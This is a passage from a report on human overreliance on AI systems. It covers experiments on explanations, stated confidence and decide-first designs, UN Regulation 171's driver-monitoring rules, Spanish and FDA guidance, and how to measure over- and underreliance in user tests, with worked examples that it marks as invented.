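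On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that an agent can hand some cases back to a person, which somewhat weakens the EDPS's doubt that a system will hand over unusual ones. But an agent asks when it detects that it is uncertain, and the dangerous cases include those where it is confident and wrong.

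User studies published in 2026 by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also support the EDPS's doubts about explanations. Participants looked for errors in the work of an agent that operates a computer. With a redesigned record of the agent's steps, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Bank staff would probably say that such a record had improved their oversight, even if their judgements were no more accurate.

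None of this work covers the staff the FSB has in mind. Anthropic sells the product it studied, and its figures record what users did but not which errors they missed. Programmers can also test an agent's code and undo most changes, while a bank employee who approves a payment may not be able to get the money back.

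## Designing a product that keeps people checking

Even if the council required its reviewers to check every proposed refusal and allowed eight minutes for each, some would still glance at the recommendation, find it plausible and approve it in thirty seconds. Whether they check depends partly on things designers control, such as what the screen shows, in what order, and how the vendor describes the product.

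Researchers have tested most of the obvious measures for keeping people checking. Many of them make people accept fewer outputs overall, including correct ones, which replaces overreliance with underreliance. A measure is worth using if it reduces acceptance of wrong outputs more than acceptance of correct ones.

### Explanations

Many products explain their outputs, for example by highlighting the words in an application that counted against it. Designers hope that a user who sees a bad reason will reject the answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) with about 1,600 people online, who judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive and answered questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the test questions, roughly as often as people alone. People and AI together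 did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

Explanations from language models have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, but that clue may disappear with more fluent models. Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the extra text did not make it more accurate.

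Some explanations do reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. In five studies, 731 people tried to solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in hard mazes, where checking without one took a lot of effort. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to follow, and it fell when people could earn more for a right answer.

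A simplified version of this trade-off fits in one line. A reviewer has reason to check if

p·d·v > t

where *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *t* the minutes a check takes, and *v* what finding one error is worth to the reviewer, in minutes of their own time. The council's software is wrong 5 percent of the time, and an eight-minute check finds 80 percent of the errors. Checking is therefore worthwhile to a reviewer who values finding one error at more than 200 minutes (8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 200). If the screen puts each payslip beside the income figure that the software took from it, and the check drops to two minutes, 50 minutes is enough. If the developers then cut the error rate to 1 percent, the threshold climbs to 250.

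Nobody does this calculation at work, but it explains why the same kind of explanation can help in one product and fail in another. It also suggests that a better model can cancel out the benefits of a good interface.

Raising *v* has limits too. In one experiment on "cognitive surrender", Shaw and Nave paid participants for each right answer and gave them immediate feedback. Scores improved, but a chatbot's wrong answers still lowered them.

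### Evidence beside the output

The payslip differs from an explanation because the reviewer can judge it without trusting the software. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si and colleagues, 2024), 80 people checked factual claims with either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from a search. They were about equally accurate with both and faster with the explanations, but they tended to follow wrong explanations. Showing them one explanation for and one against each claim reduced overreliance, though they still did no better than with the search results.

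Evidence takes time to read, and a plausible but irrelevant source can make matters worse, as it may have done for the physicians who used CORA. A link to a forty-page guideline leaves most of the checking to users, who may treat the link as proof. The exact sentence, shown with enough surrounding text to judge it, is easier to check.

When the system chooses which evidence to show, reviewers can't tell from that evidence what it left out. If the council's software skipped a payslip, a neat display of the ones it used would make reviewers less likely to suspect the omission. The screen should therefore also list the documents that the software received but did not use, which is close to the FDA's advice to flag missing data.

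### Stated confidence

A product can also state how sure it is, as a percentage or in words. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this with a model that predicted people's incomes. Confidence scores helped participants match their trust to the model's reliability, but their decisions did not become more accurate. One likely reason is that people who doubt a prediction still need some knowledge of their own to decide the case.

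When a system writes prose, its wording can affect how much people rely on it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (*"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, 2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed with the system less and got more questions right when its answers expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that might be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were better at judging a language model's accuracy when its wording reflected its internal confidence.

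Checking the cases marked uncertain takes a modest share of reviewers' time if the software's confidence is accurate. Suppose the council's software marks 60 of its 600 daily cases as uncertain, and these include 20 of the 30 errors. Proper checks on the 60 take 480 minutes, a third of the four reviewers' time, and catch 16 errors. But the other ten errors are now labelled as confident, which signals to reviewers that they can relax. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, predictions made with low confidence also worsened radiologists' diagnoses, so displaying doubt doesn't ensure that people use it well.

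### Deciding first, waiting and asking

A cognitive forcing step makes users think before they accept an output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right about three-quarters of the time. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer, some waited about half a minute for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

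Participants in these groups followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than those who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably drop the most effective designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so the users who need the most help may benefit least.

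Asking experts to decide before they see the AI's answer has had mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They rated the tool as less useful, but took no longer to do the task. Deciding first may also have caused the underreliance in the studies by Campagner and colleagues.

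Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested further measures with a language model. Their 400 participants answered law school admission questions or estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with the model's advice. One group's advice carried a disclaimer, another's had its uncertain parts highlighted, and a third's left out the explicit answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning. The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

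A 30-second wait on all 600 of the council's cases would also take 300 minutes a day, more than a fifth of the reviewers' time. It would make more sense to add a step only to the 150 proposed refusals and make it part of the check. The reviewer could enter the household's income from the payslips before the recommendation appears. A mismatch with the system's figure would then point to the error, which a delay alone can't do.

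### Warnings

The easiest measure to add is a notice that the system can make mistakes. Such a notice doesn't help users judge the case in front of them, and they soon stop reading it. The driver in the Mountain View Tesla crash was not watching the road, despite the many warnings in the car's manual.

Warnings are more useful when something in the case or in the user's behaviour triggers them. They need a sensible threshold, because people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false. Regulators have gone furthest with this kind of warning in cars.

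### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that apply in the European Union, Britain and Japan, among other places. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the conditions for approving cars with driver control assistance systems, its term for Level 2 systems. It has been in force since 22 September 2024 and does not apply in the United States.

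Its introduction describes the problem much as Bainbridge did. The better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust it always to work and the less the driver supervises it over time, even to the point of mistaking it for full automation. In the terms of the formula, *p* falls and checking stops being worthwhile. *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024) discusses a study which found that Tesla drivers did not seem to trust Autopilot to a dangerous degree, and which suggested that the system's frequent failures kept them alert. Regulators would not approve frequent failures as a way to keep drivers alert, so they have to find another way to hold drivers' attention.

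Paragraph 5.1.2 requires manufacturers to "avoid driver overreliance" and make sure drivers know which mode the car is in. This duty is stronger than the one in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which only mentions enabling people to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely. But manufacturers show that they comply by meeting the regulation's rules on information, monitoring and warnings, and the paragraph does not require them to prove to the approval authority that drivers rely on the system less. The regulation separately requires manufacturers to monitor the systems in service.

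The car must monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. Above 10 km/h, the original text sets these latest times, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away:

| Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds: visual request to take the wheel (up to 10 seconds if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road) | 5 seconds: request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration as well as a visual signal |
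| 10 seconds after that request: the car adds a sound or vibration | 8 seconds: stronger request, always with a sound or vibration |
| | 13 seconds: instruction to take control at once |
| 10 seconds after the stronger request: the car begins a safe stop | 18 seconds: the car begins a safe stop |

A driver who looks away at 120 km/h could therefore travel 600 metres before the car begins to stop. The older rules were much looser. According to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), they monitored only the driver's hands, allowed 15 seconds before the first warning, and let a driver go a minute without touching the wheel before the system switched itself off. In that minute, a car at 120 km/h would cover two kilometres.

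Several details of the regulation address habits that crash investigators have seen, such as the brief glances that reset the warning timer in Ford's BlueCruise. A glance must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and manufacturers need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods. The dashboard does not count as a place the driver needs to look. If the car has begun a safe stop more than once, the system must stay off until the next trip.

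Mütze, an automation specialist at the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, welcomed most of this but objected to the five seconds. A 2006 study found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rules on distraction warnings allow 3.5 seconds at higher speeds and extend that only in exceptional situations. Mütze also cites research in which drivers with experience of assisted-driving systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually.

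According to the regulation's introduction, monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but currently can't assess "cognitive disengagement" directly. Changing the timings would not remove this limit, because a driver can watch the road while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down a reading without taking it in.

### Hands off, and manoeuvres the car starts

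The rules have since changed to let the car do more. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists as adopted a first set of amendments that allowed cars to skip the hands-on request or to start manoeuvres themselves. ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features that blur the lines* (2025) reported that both features would work only on motorways, and that the car could start a lane change only while the driver's hands were on the wheel. The Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and Britain had asked questions about safety and wanted more data before discussing combining the two. BMW then became the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval for a hands-off system under the regulation, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025).

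A second set of amendments allows the combination on motorways, where a car may start overtaking by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel, as ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) explains. On other roads, including city streets, the car may start manoeuvres only if the driver is holding the wheel. The UN working party endorsed the amendments in January 2026, and the committee that votes on UN vehicle rules adopted them in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). In May the working party also sent another proposal to a November vote. It would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without prompting the driver to hold the wheel, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes.

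ETSC objects that the driver remains responsible for everything the car does, including manoeuvres the driver did not choose. At a roundabout or a pedestrian crossing, there may be no time to override the car unless the driver already has a foot on the brake. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), Mütze called it "a recipe for disaster" to ask someone to monitor a machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second. The main safeguard is a requirement that the driver look ahead, which does not prove the driver is paying attention. ETSC would prefer regulators to concentrate on automated driving, in which the system takes responsibility while it is on. The same UN meeting in June adopted a regulation for such systems.

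The first argument for the amendments is that the systems could prevent accidents. Bocharov (2021), in a presentation that also listed the industry's requests, named speeding, short following distances and drivers' misjudgements as main causes of accidents, and argued that continuous assistance would reduce the driver's workload and encourage safer distances. It is also reasonable to argue that replacing hands-on-wheel monitoring with a camera that follows the driver's eyes may lose less than it seems, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, as the Mountain View crash showed. Norway had reservations about the second set of amendments but welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring.

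There is little evidence of a safety benefit. In January 2026 China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway raised a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the task force replied that each set of amendments added new uses and was not meant to repair safety faults in the previous ones. The reply did not address whether the earlier versions had been evaluated. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from all delegations. ETSC's *Letter on Concerns Exemptions Hands Off Driving Art 39 Procedure* quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the American insurers' research body, as calling partial automation a convenience feature with no evidence that it makes driving safer.

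I find ETSC's argument stronger for city streets than for motorways, where the road is simpler and an attentive driver has more time. But nobody has published the comparison that would settle it, and Europe has no dedicated authority to investigate crashes involving these systems.

### Names and marketing

Drivers form expectations of a system before they first use it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 American drivers about Level 2 systems, telling them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured beliefs, not driving, but a name is much easier to change before launch than afterwards.

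Under Regulation 171, manufacturers may not mislead customers about a system's capabilities, limits or level of automation when they describe it. According to the regulation's introduction, they also should not advertise with terms that national authorities consider misleading. They must provide free, plain information about what the system can't do. Britain has gone further. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* consults on which terms to reserve for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. Using a reserved term to market a driver assistance system would break the law.

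Overselling a product can also lead people to stop using it. The FIA, the international motoring federation, warned in its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people who mistake driver assistance for self-driving may trust it too much, or may come to distrust it and switch it off. The same applies to software sold as an "AI doctor" or "AI lawyer". A hospital might expect an "AI doctor" to make no errors and stop using it after finding two.

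### Training and planted errors

Telling people about automation bias has a modest effect. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, reported that training about the bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong instruction) in a simulated flight task, but not errors of omission (missing a problem the aid did not flag). To avoid errors of omission, students have to remember to check without a prompt. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

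Letting people experience an aid's failures seems to keep them checking better than telling them it can fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met a few failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly. The training did not eliminate overreliance, and the sample was small.

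Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends this kind of practice in the December 2025 revision of its non-binding guide to Article 14 of the AI Act. It suggests two measures against automation bias. One is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether staff notice. The other is training followed by an assessment of what people learned.

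One of the guide's examples is software for granting aid, much like the council's. In forced error mode, the software might propose an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official must notice this, mark it as wrong and enter the right range. In another example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and a doctor must reject it. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because an error planted during live use could lead to a real one.

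The restriction is sensible for insulin, but it weakens the training. Staff in a test environment know they may be tested, so they will probably check more carefully than they do in their normal work. The guide also doesn't specify how many planted errors a person should catch. The council would have to set its own pass mark and decide what to do with a reviewer who fails.

For high-risk systems, the guide usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. It discourages review after the fact because some harms are hard to reverse. The system should record both what it proposed and what the person decided, which would let the council see how often reviewers disagree with the software. The guide also recommends plain-language explanations for each audience, including telling applicants what would have to change for them to qualify.

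### When the checking itself is dull

People with good evidence, sound training and enough time can still find checking so tedious that their attention drifts. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five of the assistant's conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour and write feedback on it.

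The researchers used action research, a method that repeats cycles of observation and change. One of them sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the team held workshops after six and twelve weeks. The tutors found the task repetitive. They felt little connection with the students, whose names they could not see, and did not know whether their feedback changed anything. The team then made six changes to the interface for the final weeks. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors gave them a sense of community, which they valued.

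The tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and they had some reason to. The team used their feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't give overseers a sense of impact if their corrections have no visible effect. In the formula, *v* is low for a tutor who never learns what a correction achieved. The council could raise *v* cheaply by telling reviewers each month which of their corrections had changed a family's grant.

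The study examined how the tutors experienced their work, not whether they caught more errors. It covered only eight people on one course, too few to support general claims. The filter might even do harm, since tutors who pick the interesting conversations may miss errors in the dull ones they skip. Having tutors also check a random share of conversations would guard against that, but it would bring back some of the boredom the filter removed.

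The paper also uses a distinction from Baum and Laux that complicates the Spanish advice. In their view, a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and provides no oversight if they approve routinely. Oversight requires a judgement at least partly independent of the system. This favours steps such as having reviewers enter the income before they see the recommendation, so that they have their own judgement to compare with it.

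### Matching the measure to the error

Most of the measures act on an output, so they do little to prevent errors when the system gives no output. The table's "likely" and "possible" ratings are inferred from how each measure works, because researchers have tested remedies for errors of omission much less than remedies for other errors.

| Measure | Errors of commission | Errors of omission | Main cost or risk |
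|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of the output | No reliable reduction; can increase them | Little help, since there is nothing to explain | People accept more wrong answers |
| Evidence that makes checking quick | Reduced in several experiments | Possible help if the screen also lists what the system did not use | A source may seem to support a wrong answer |
| Stated confidence | Mixed; helps most when confidence tracks accuracy | Little help when the system gives no output | Less checking of confident errors |
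| Deciding first | Reduced | Likely reduction, because users search before they see what the system marked | Users reject more right advice |
| Delays, or advice only on request | Reduced in the 2021 experiment | Untested in the experiments above | Time, and users dislike it |
| General disclaimers | Reduced in one 2025 test, along with use of good advice | Unlikely to help | Underreliance; people stop reading them |
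| Warnings triggered by inattention | Possible help if the user is looking away | Main target, but a wandering mind goes undetected | Nuisance alarms |
| Training about automation bias | Reduced in a flight simulation | No reduction in the same study | Staff time; trained physicians still followed wrong advice |
| Practice with planted errors | More checking in a small study; some errors remain | Possible help if the exercise includes missed cases | Staff may be more alert in tests than at work |
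| Names that do not oversell | Possible reduction; the evidence concerns beliefs | Possible reduction, for the same reason | Weaker marketing |

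## Testing for overreliance before release and after

The council could require its reviewers to enter a family's income before they see the software's recommendation, but it can't know from published experiments whether that step would work with its own staff, because those experiments involved different people, tasks and errors. To find out, someone has to show people who do this job some of the software's mistakes and count how many they accept.

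Asking users how much they rely on an AI system is cheaper than measuring their behavior, but a company learns much less from it. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed the system's advice, accounting for about 18 percent of the variation.

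### Setting up the test

Suppose the software's supplier recruits 20 grant reviewers from several councils and gives each of them 40 applications, including 10 on which the software is wrong. The test could run as follows:

1. Recruit people who do the job, both new and experienced.
2. Give them their usual tools, workload and time per case.
3. Have them record an answer without the software, then show them its output and let them change their answer.
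4. Include wrong outputs, and settle the right answers beforehand.
5. Have comparison groups work on the same cases under other conditions.
6. Write down in advance which result would stop the release.

Academic studies often recruit the wrong people. Of the 22 experiments covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used lay people or online crowd workers, and about half of the 22 listed a poor match between their participants or tasks and real use as a limitation. The experiments averaged 309 participants. A sample that large gives a precise figure, but the council would learn more from testing 20 grant reviewers than from testing 309 people who have never checked payslips as part of their job.

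The time allowed matters as much. If the council will give its staff 2.4 minutes per case, a test that allows eight will make the product look safer than it is. Forty applications at eight minutes each take more than five hours, long enough for attention to fade.

Unless reviewers give an answer before they see the recommendation, a test can't show whether someone who accepts a wrong refusal was persuaded by the software or would have refused the family anyway. But deciding first is also a cognitive forcing step, so a test that requires it will probably understate overreliance in a product that displays its recommendation straight away.

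A test that asks people for an answer before and after they see the software's output should include comparison groups. One should use the product exactly as the supplier intends to ship it, to show how much giving a first answer changed behaviour. Another should work without the software, to check the first answers, which people may give carelessly if they know they can revise them.

The wrong outputs in a test should be errors that the software really makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, tested people with a classifier that identified fake hotel reviews and was right 86 percent of the time. They gave each participant 16 reviews, chosen so that the classifier was wrong on eight. The errors were genuine but far more frequent than they would be in normal use. Participants got feedback on two practice reviews but none during the test, so they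 could not work out how often the classifier failed.

Some of the errors in the council's test should not be visible on the screen, such as when the software skips a payslip. Experienced assessors should agree on the right decision for every case without seeing what the software recommended, because automation bias can affect them too.

### The measures

Two simple rates describe what people did with the outputs:

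overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs shown

On a yes-or-no decision, these are 1 − *c* and 1 − *r* in the formula for team accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues proposed another pair, which also uses the first answer:

relative AI reliance = times the user switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ times the user's first answer was wrong and the advice right

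relative self-reliance = times the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the user's first answer was right and the advice wrong

Each decision in the test ends in one of eight ways. The counts below are invented, for 20 reviewers with 40 applications each:

| First answer | Software | Final answer | Cases | Simple rates | Schemmer and colleagues' pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 28 | Overreliance | Not counted |
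| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 32 | Overreliance | Lowers relative self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 128 | Appropriate reliance | Raises relative self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 36 | Underreliance | Lowers relative AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 54 | Appropriate reliance | Raises relative AI reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted |
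| Right | Right | Right | 510 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Reviewers accepted 60 of the 200 wrong outputs (28 + 32), an overreliance rate of 30 percent. They rejected 36 of the 600 correct ones, an underreliance rate of 6 percent. Relative AI reliance was 60 percent (54 ÷ 90) and relative self-reliance was 80 percent (128 ÷ 160).

In 28 of the 60 accepted errors, the reviewer had already made the same mistake alone. In the other 32, the reviewer had been right alone but switched to the software's wrong answer. The council needs the total of 60, because a wrongly refused family is no better off when the reviewer had made the same mistake alone. The supplier needs the 32, because those are the errors that better screen design is most likely to reduce. Better training may help with the 28. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the software only confirms the user's answer,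 on the grounds that nobody can tell whether the user relied on the software or on their own judgment.

The two simple rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The 30 percent is a share of the software's wrong outputs, and the 6 percent is a share of its correct ones. The software is wrong on a quarter of the test cases but on only 5 percent of cases in use. If reviewers behaved the same way at work, they would correct 3.5 percent of all decisions (0.70 × 0.05) and make 5.7 percent wrong (0.06 × 0.95). The 6 percent rate would then lead to more wrong decisions than the 30 percent rate. This could still be acceptable if the reviewers' corrections mostly saved families from wrong refusals and their own mistakes were mostly wrong approvals, so the supplier should also report the rates separately for each type of decision.

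Schemmer and colleagues found a similar imbalance among their 199 participants. Without explanations, participants who were wrong at first switched to correct advice 29.6 percent of the time, while those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 71.9 percent of the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the classifier raised the first figure to 38.9 percent, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and left the second about the same (69.5 percent). People judging hotel reviews on their own were right about 55 percent of the time, so they had little basis for choosing between their own view and the classifier's.

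The physicians who used CORA did not show this imbalance, so a company can't use either study's figures as a benchmark for its own product.

### Agreement is a poor measure

Many companies can already count how often users agree with their system, as researchers do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which users changed their answer to match the system's. Each appeared in eight of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and neither takes account of whether the system was right.

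Suppose two reviewers each see 100 outputs, of which ten are wrong. The first accepts the 90 right outputs and rejects the ten wrong ones. The second accepts all ten wrong outputs and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the other ten. Both agree with the software 90 percent of the time, although the first made no mistakes and the second missed every error.

A combined score can also improve when users are no better at catching the AI's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on advice from an AI that uses more than one kind of input. Adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A supplier that published only the combined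 score could advertise an improvement without disclosing the result for wrong advice.

Even the separate rates don't show why people go wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always makes the best bet. People can fall short of that ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases, even if they follow it about as often as the ideal decision-maker would (discrimination loss).

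Suppose a reviewer and the software disagree on 100 yes-or-no decisions. The software displays high confidence in 50 of them and is right in 45. It displays low confidence in the other 50 and is right in 15, so the reviewer is right in the remaining 35. The reviewer does best by following the software when it is confident and their own judgement otherwise, which gives 80 right decisions (45 + 35). Always following the software gives 60.

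| Reviewer | Follows the software | Right decisions | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | In the 50 confident cases | 80 | None |
| Anna | In 50 cases, without regard to confidence | 50 | Discrimination |
| Ben | In all 50 confident cases and 30 of the others | 68 | Reliance |

Anna follows the software exactly as often as the ideal reviewer but does worse than someone who accepts every recommendation. She needs to notice the confidence display, or be given a reason to look at it, so telling her to trust the software more or less would not address her problem. Ben reads the display correctly but follows the software too often. He might improve if he learned how often its low-confidence recommendations are wrong.

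Guo and colleagues also measure the loss in terms of what is at stake, such as money or correct decisions. If the reviewer and the software were equally likely to be right in every case, it wouldn't matter whether the reviewer followed the software, so a "wrong" level of reliance would cause no loss.

### How certain the result is

The council assumed that a proper check catches 80 percent of errors. In the invented test, reviewers with eight minutes per case caught 70 percent. Whether that contradicts the assumption depends on the margin of error, which the usual calculation understates.

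If all 200 decisions on wrong outputs were independent, the 95 percent margin around the 30 percent overreliance rate would be:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) = 0.064, or about 6 points

The true overreliance rate would then probably lie between 24 and 36 percent, so reviewers would catch 64 to 76 percent of errors. The council's 80 percent would be too optimistic.

But the decisions came from 20 people with ten each, and people differ. Some reviewers accept nearly everything and others check nearly everything, so a second decision by the same person adds less information than a decision by somebody new. Statisticians express this as a within-user correlation, which is 0 if knowing one of a person's decisions is no help in predicting the next, and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. The correlation widens the margin by the square root of the "design effect":

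design effect = 1 + (decisions per user − 1) × correlation

With ten decisions per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same reviewer, the design effect is 2.8 (1 + 9 × 0.2). The margin of error grows by a factor of 1.67, the square root of the design effect, to about 11 points (6.4 × 1.67 = 10.6). The 200 decisions carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. Reviewers might catch anywhere from 59 to 81 percent of errors, a range that barely includes the council's assumption.

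The same formula shows how to spend the next round of testing money:

| Users | Wrong outputs per user | Decisions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 10.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 9.8 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 8.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 7.5 points |

Doubling the number of reviewers helps far more than doubling the errors each one sees, which makes little difference. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption here, so a supplier should estimate it from a pilot. If all 20 reviewers see the same ten errors, the result also depends on which ten they are. Drawing each reviewer's errors at random from a larger pool reduces this dependence.

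Comparing two designs takes even more people. With 20 users in each group and overreliance rates near 30 percent, the margin of error for the difference is about 15 percentage points (10.6 × √2), so the test could easily fail to detect a drop from 30 to 20 percent. A supplier that reports "no significant difference" between its screen and a safer one may have tested too few people to detect a difference.

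### What the FDA asks for

Regulators have written more about testing for overreliance in medical devices than in any other field. In draft guidance of 7 January 2025, the FDA (2025) recommended what makers of AI-enabled devices should include when they apply to sell one. The guidance is not binding and still appears to be a draft. Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, has said that the agency plans to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive. An FDA agenda lists the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority documents.

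The FDA wants makers to describe the intended users, their training, the workflow, and how much the device automates compared with current practice. Its definition of users includes administrators who decide how to deploy the device. It also asks makers not to use "validation" to mean tuning a model, as AI developers often do. The FDA uses the word to mean objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use.

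In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026), who work at Emergo by UL, a consultancy for device makers, summarise what this means for testing with users. They write that makers should analyse the risks of overreliance, underreliance and automation bias, and test whether users can tell when to question or override an output. For software that predicts sepsis, a maker should check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is in it. In some cases the maker may need to compare the human-AI team with a person using a similar device without AI, one of the comparison groups in the protocol above.

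A product can pass a human factors validation test that does not measure overreliance. A clinician may correctly explain what triggered one alert and still follow a wrong one later. Older FDA guidance, from 2016, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group for these tests. That is enough to reveal common kinds of mistake, but too few to estimate an overreliance rate precisely. If 15 people each saw ten wrong outputs and followed 30 percent of them overall, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between responses from the same person.

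#### The 2026 human factors guidance

In late May 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on when makers must send it evidence about how people use a device. It applies to medical devices in general, with or without AI. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, describes three categories of submission:

- Category 1, for modified devices only: a conclusion and a short summary.
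- Category 2: an explanation of why the device has no critical tasks, or why a change doesn't affect them. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all.
- Category 3: a full report that includes a validation test with users.

Four questions determine the category. Makers ask whether the submission concerns a change to an existing device (A), whether the change affects the interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling (B), and whether there are new or affected critical tasks (C). The last question, which the FDA added after the 2022 draft, is whether it needs to see the test data, given the interface's history of use, its complexity, and how well existing measures control the risk (D). Lenz had thought the draft would require test data from more makers.

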